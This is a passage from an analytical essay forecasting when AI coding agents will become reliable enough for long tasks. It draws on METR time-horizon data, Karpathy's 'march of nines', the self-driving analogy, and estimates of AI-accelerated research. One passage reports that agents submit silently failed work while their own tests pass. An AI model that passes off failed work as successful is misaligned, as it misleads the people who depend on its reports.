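The choice of curve affects the forecast more than the exact doubling time does. If the doubling time were 3.6 months, as reported for METR's newer tasks, the two 99% dates would come four and seven months earlier but would still be more than a year apart.

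The 24-month figure is probably optimistic for Opus 4.6. METR's two fits put that model's 99% horizon at about two minutes and about 20 seconds, which would mean waiting 34 or 45 months. But both figures are extrapolations and may be too short.

### Do all horizons double together?

These dates rest on the disputed assumption that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. METR expects similar growth at every success rate. In its data, the 80% horizon has recently grown more slowly than the 50% horizon, though the difference may not be real. If the 99% horizon doubled every six months instead of every 4.3, it would take 34 months to reach eight hours starting from 10 minutes, or 58 months starting from 37 seconds.

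Naam thinks the problem is already visible in company data. He estimates from benchmark scores that the best model had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work, which puts OpenAI's estimate at about 12 minutes. Even if it doubled every 4.3 months, a 12-minute horizon would take about 23 months to reach eight hours. Naam reports that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than that kind of extrapolation predicts.

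A few months of data from one company can't establish a long-run trend, and employees may have started giving agents harder jobs. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But if the slower growth continued, the forecasts based on METR's tasks would be increasingly wrong for ordinary company work, even if they stayed right for those tasks.

### The march of nines

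The best-known pessimistic argument comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. In the October 2025 podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the host, Patel, that improving reliability is a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% reliability is two nines, and 99.9% is three. He said each nine takes the same amount of work. He thought his team had gained two or three nines in five years and that more remained.

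Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, applies the argument to coding agents in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (2026). He says people often see a technology reach 90% reliability and wrongly assume that the last 10% will take a tenth as much time and money. Going from 90% to 99% means making a tenth as many mistakes, which Gorman says is just as hard as getting to 90% was.

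If each nine takes the same amount of work, failures fall exponentially as work continues. METR's trend has the same form, so the disagreement is mostly about how long a nine takes. If the hazard rate is constant, cutting failures on a task of fixed length to a tenth requires a horizon ten times as long, which takes about 14 months at METR's pace. If k is 0.6, the horizon must be 46 times as long, which takes about 24 months. Karpathy's two or three nines in five years work out to 20 to 30 months each.

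Gorman also makes the stronger claim that perfect reliability is a wall that pushes back "exponentially harder" as one approaches it. If every nine of reliability took the same amount of work, reaching four nines (99.99%) would take four times as much work as reaching one (90%). If each nine took twice as much work as the one before, reaching four would take 15 times as much. Neither Gorman nor Karpathy gives measurements that would show which pattern holds for coding agents.

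Gorman suspects that the most economical way to use coding agents stops well short of full autonomy and keeps a person involved. An agent's reliability depends on how often the model is right and how often a check catches its mistakes before they spread. Even at 99.9% reliability per step, which Gorman thinks is better than most development teams have ever managed, long runs are likely to fail, and better checks cost money. This argument doesn't depend on the exact cost of each additional nine of reliability, and its conclusion could be true even if models had no fundamental limit.

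### What took self-driving cars so long?

Self-driving cars are the usual example of a technology that worked in demonstrations long before it was ready. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986. Around 2014, Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. It drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close.

Driverless cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but most people still need a driving licence. In his interview with Patel, Karpathy said self-driving was "nowhere near done". He pointed to the small number of cars, their cost, and the remote staff who help them. "We haven't actually removed the person," he said, though he added that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system.

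How far the comparison applies to coding agents depends on why self-driving cars took so long. Patel suggested that much of the delay came from basic perception and common sense, such as understanding someone who is waving traffic down another road. Today's models already have a good deal of this, though Karpathy wasn't sure how much they really get without extra work, since they still have many gaps. If Patel is right, the delay came largely from capability limits that coding agents may not share, and it is weak evidence of how long each additional nine of reliability takes. If most of the delay came from rare failures, as Karpathy's account implies, coding agents could face a similar wait.

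He also thought that software could be harder in some ways, because software engineering is far more varied than driving and the damage from one mistake is almost unlimited. A single bug can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel put a human driver's error rate at about one mistake every seven years. A thousand copies of a coding agent, each working at human speed, would together do seven years of work in under three days.

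### Is software more forgiving than traffic?

Software has advantages that cars lack. Programmers can test a change before releasing it, ask the model to try again if the change fails, and often undo it if it causes trouble. Copies of a model are also much cheaper than cars, as Patel pointed out, and a developer can spread training costs over all its users. Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier" than anything in the physical world.

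However, a retry often fails too. When the most accurate agents in the Princeton study failed a task, a rerun would have succeeded only about a quarter of the time. At that rate, a second attempt raises a 90% success rate to about 92.5%, compared with 99% if attempts failed independently. Retrying also requires a check that detects the failure, and agents' own tests have usually passed when they submit a silent failure. Undoing a change limits the damage from many mistakes, but it can't make leaked data private again.

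Many uses don't need a 99% success rate. In the earlier delegation example, an agent was worth using once it succeeded half the time. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that real tasks often require 95% or more, but said the right figure was unclear. People don't reach 99% on METR's longer tasks either, but Epoch AI doesn't think this justifies a lower standard for agents, partly because the way METR paid people encouraged them to give up early.

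BOBA-Bench also provides some evidence that models are gaining nines faster than Karpathy's experience suggests. The failure rate fell from 9.3% of requests for Opus 4.8 to 3.5% for Opus 5.5 about four months later. If that pace continued, the failure rate would fall tenfold, adding one nine, in a little over nine months. But most of the fall came between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and three models are too few to establish an exponential trend.

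### Four curves through the same points

Even the 50% forecasts become uncertain a few years ahead. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's results up to GPT-5.2, and all four matched those results about equally well. The usual exponential keeps the horizon's doubling time fixed. With a quadratic curve or a power law, the doubling time can shrink, and with an S-shaped curve, progress can level off.

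The table gives Moss's average date for each milestone. The month seems to mean about 720 hours, counted round the clock, since the dates would otherwise be hard to reconcile with METR's horizons. The 125-year figure comes from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of an AI that could automate coding.

| Pattern of growth | 50% horizon reaches one month | 80% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
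|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | October 2030 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2029 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | January 2029 | December 2029 |

The S-shaped curve almost never reaches one-month or 125-year tasks. The other curves' forecasts differ by 10 months for a one-month task at 50% reliability and by 31 months for a 125-year task. The 80% column uses Moss's marginal horizons, which are probably too short, so its dates are probably too late. Still, it shows that the wait between 50% and 80% reliability depends on the pattern of growth, lasting 25 months with exponential growth and 14 with the quadratic curve.

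METR's Thomas Kwa replied that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older models, the overall result hardly changed. METR rejects the S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because small differences early in such a curve lead to very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out.

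Each pattern also has more than one possible cause. If agents got steadily better at repairing their own mistakes, long jobs would become only slightly more likely to fail than short ones, and horizons could grow faster than exponentially. Horizons could also grow that fast if developers removed a series of limits. Growth would level off if long tasks contained an obstacle that models could not get past, or if developers ran short of money or computing power.

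### Is progress itself getting faster?

All these dates would change if models began to improve at a different speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative.

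METR's published estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

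Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. A faster pace and a single jump lead to very different forecasts, because only a faster pace would keep bringing later dates forward.

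If every horizon doubled twice as fast, the 24 and 41 months in the example would shrink to 12 and 21. But METR's estimate is about benchmark scores at one company, and such scores can rise without much improvement in the rarest failures. Horizons double every 3.6 months on METR's newer tasks, only about a fifth faster than Moss's 4.3 months.

AI can speed up research without being very reliable, because researchers can discard failed experiments and keep successful ones. A forecast of faster research may therefore depend more on the 50% horizon than on the 99% horizon. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. For that to happen, Claude would also have to get much better at work that a program can't grade. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models were worse than people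 at scoring philosophical arguments and failed to design useful evaluations.

Forecasters have recently been too cautious about the 50% horizon. In January 2026, Cotra gave an 80% chance that it would be at most about 40 hours at the end of the year. By November, models could complete tasks about a working week long, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

### Predictions for 2027 and 2028

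Testing models on one-hour tasks could distinguish between the two curves in the worked example. If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every 4.3 months, the constant-hazard curve predicts 99.8% success on these tasks by December 2027, and the Weibull curve predicts 98.2%. On 300 varied tasks, that is about one failure at most under the constant-hazard curve and five or six under the Weibull curve. The test would not require any very long tasks, but the marking would have to be nearly perfect.

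People who think models are only failing less often should expect the remaining kinds of error to become rarer together. On BOBA-Bench, Opus 5.5 fails about 2.8% of requests, and that rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for nine in ten chains to be free of errors. A new model should reach that rate by April 2027 if the failure rate keeps falling as quickly as it did between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, or by March 2028 if each tenfold drop takes 24 months. If one kind of error disappeared while the others stayed as common, that would be evidence against their view.

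The launch of ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, could test the view that models have made a breakthrough. If they have gained a general ability to explore unfamiliar problems, models finished before the launch should do well immediately, whereas models scored under 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. It would be stronger evidence if, by the end of 2027, METR's staff found most of a new model's evaluation designs useful but found none useful among a hundred from a 2026 model.

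Gorman's argument implies that at the end of 2028, companies will still find it worthwhile to have people check agents' work on important software. At the company that doubled its output of code changes, the share reviewed by a person had already fallen from 89% to 68%. If Gorman is right, this share should level off well above zero at most companies, and those that cut review further should see more faults reach their users. If companies cut human review almost entirely and faults didn't rise, agents would have become reliable much sooner than the pessimists expected.

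Those who reject the choice between a breakthrough and fewer failures should expect people to keep announcing that models have "finally got good", at different times for different kinds of work. In the delegation example, one programmer needed a 50% success rate and another, who had more to lose from mistakes, needed 83%. According to the two curves, agents reach 83% on jobs of a given length 8 to 14 months after they reach 50%. If agents became worth using for day-long side projects in December 2025, programmers who work on payment systems should report the same change for day-long jobs between August 2026 and February 2027.
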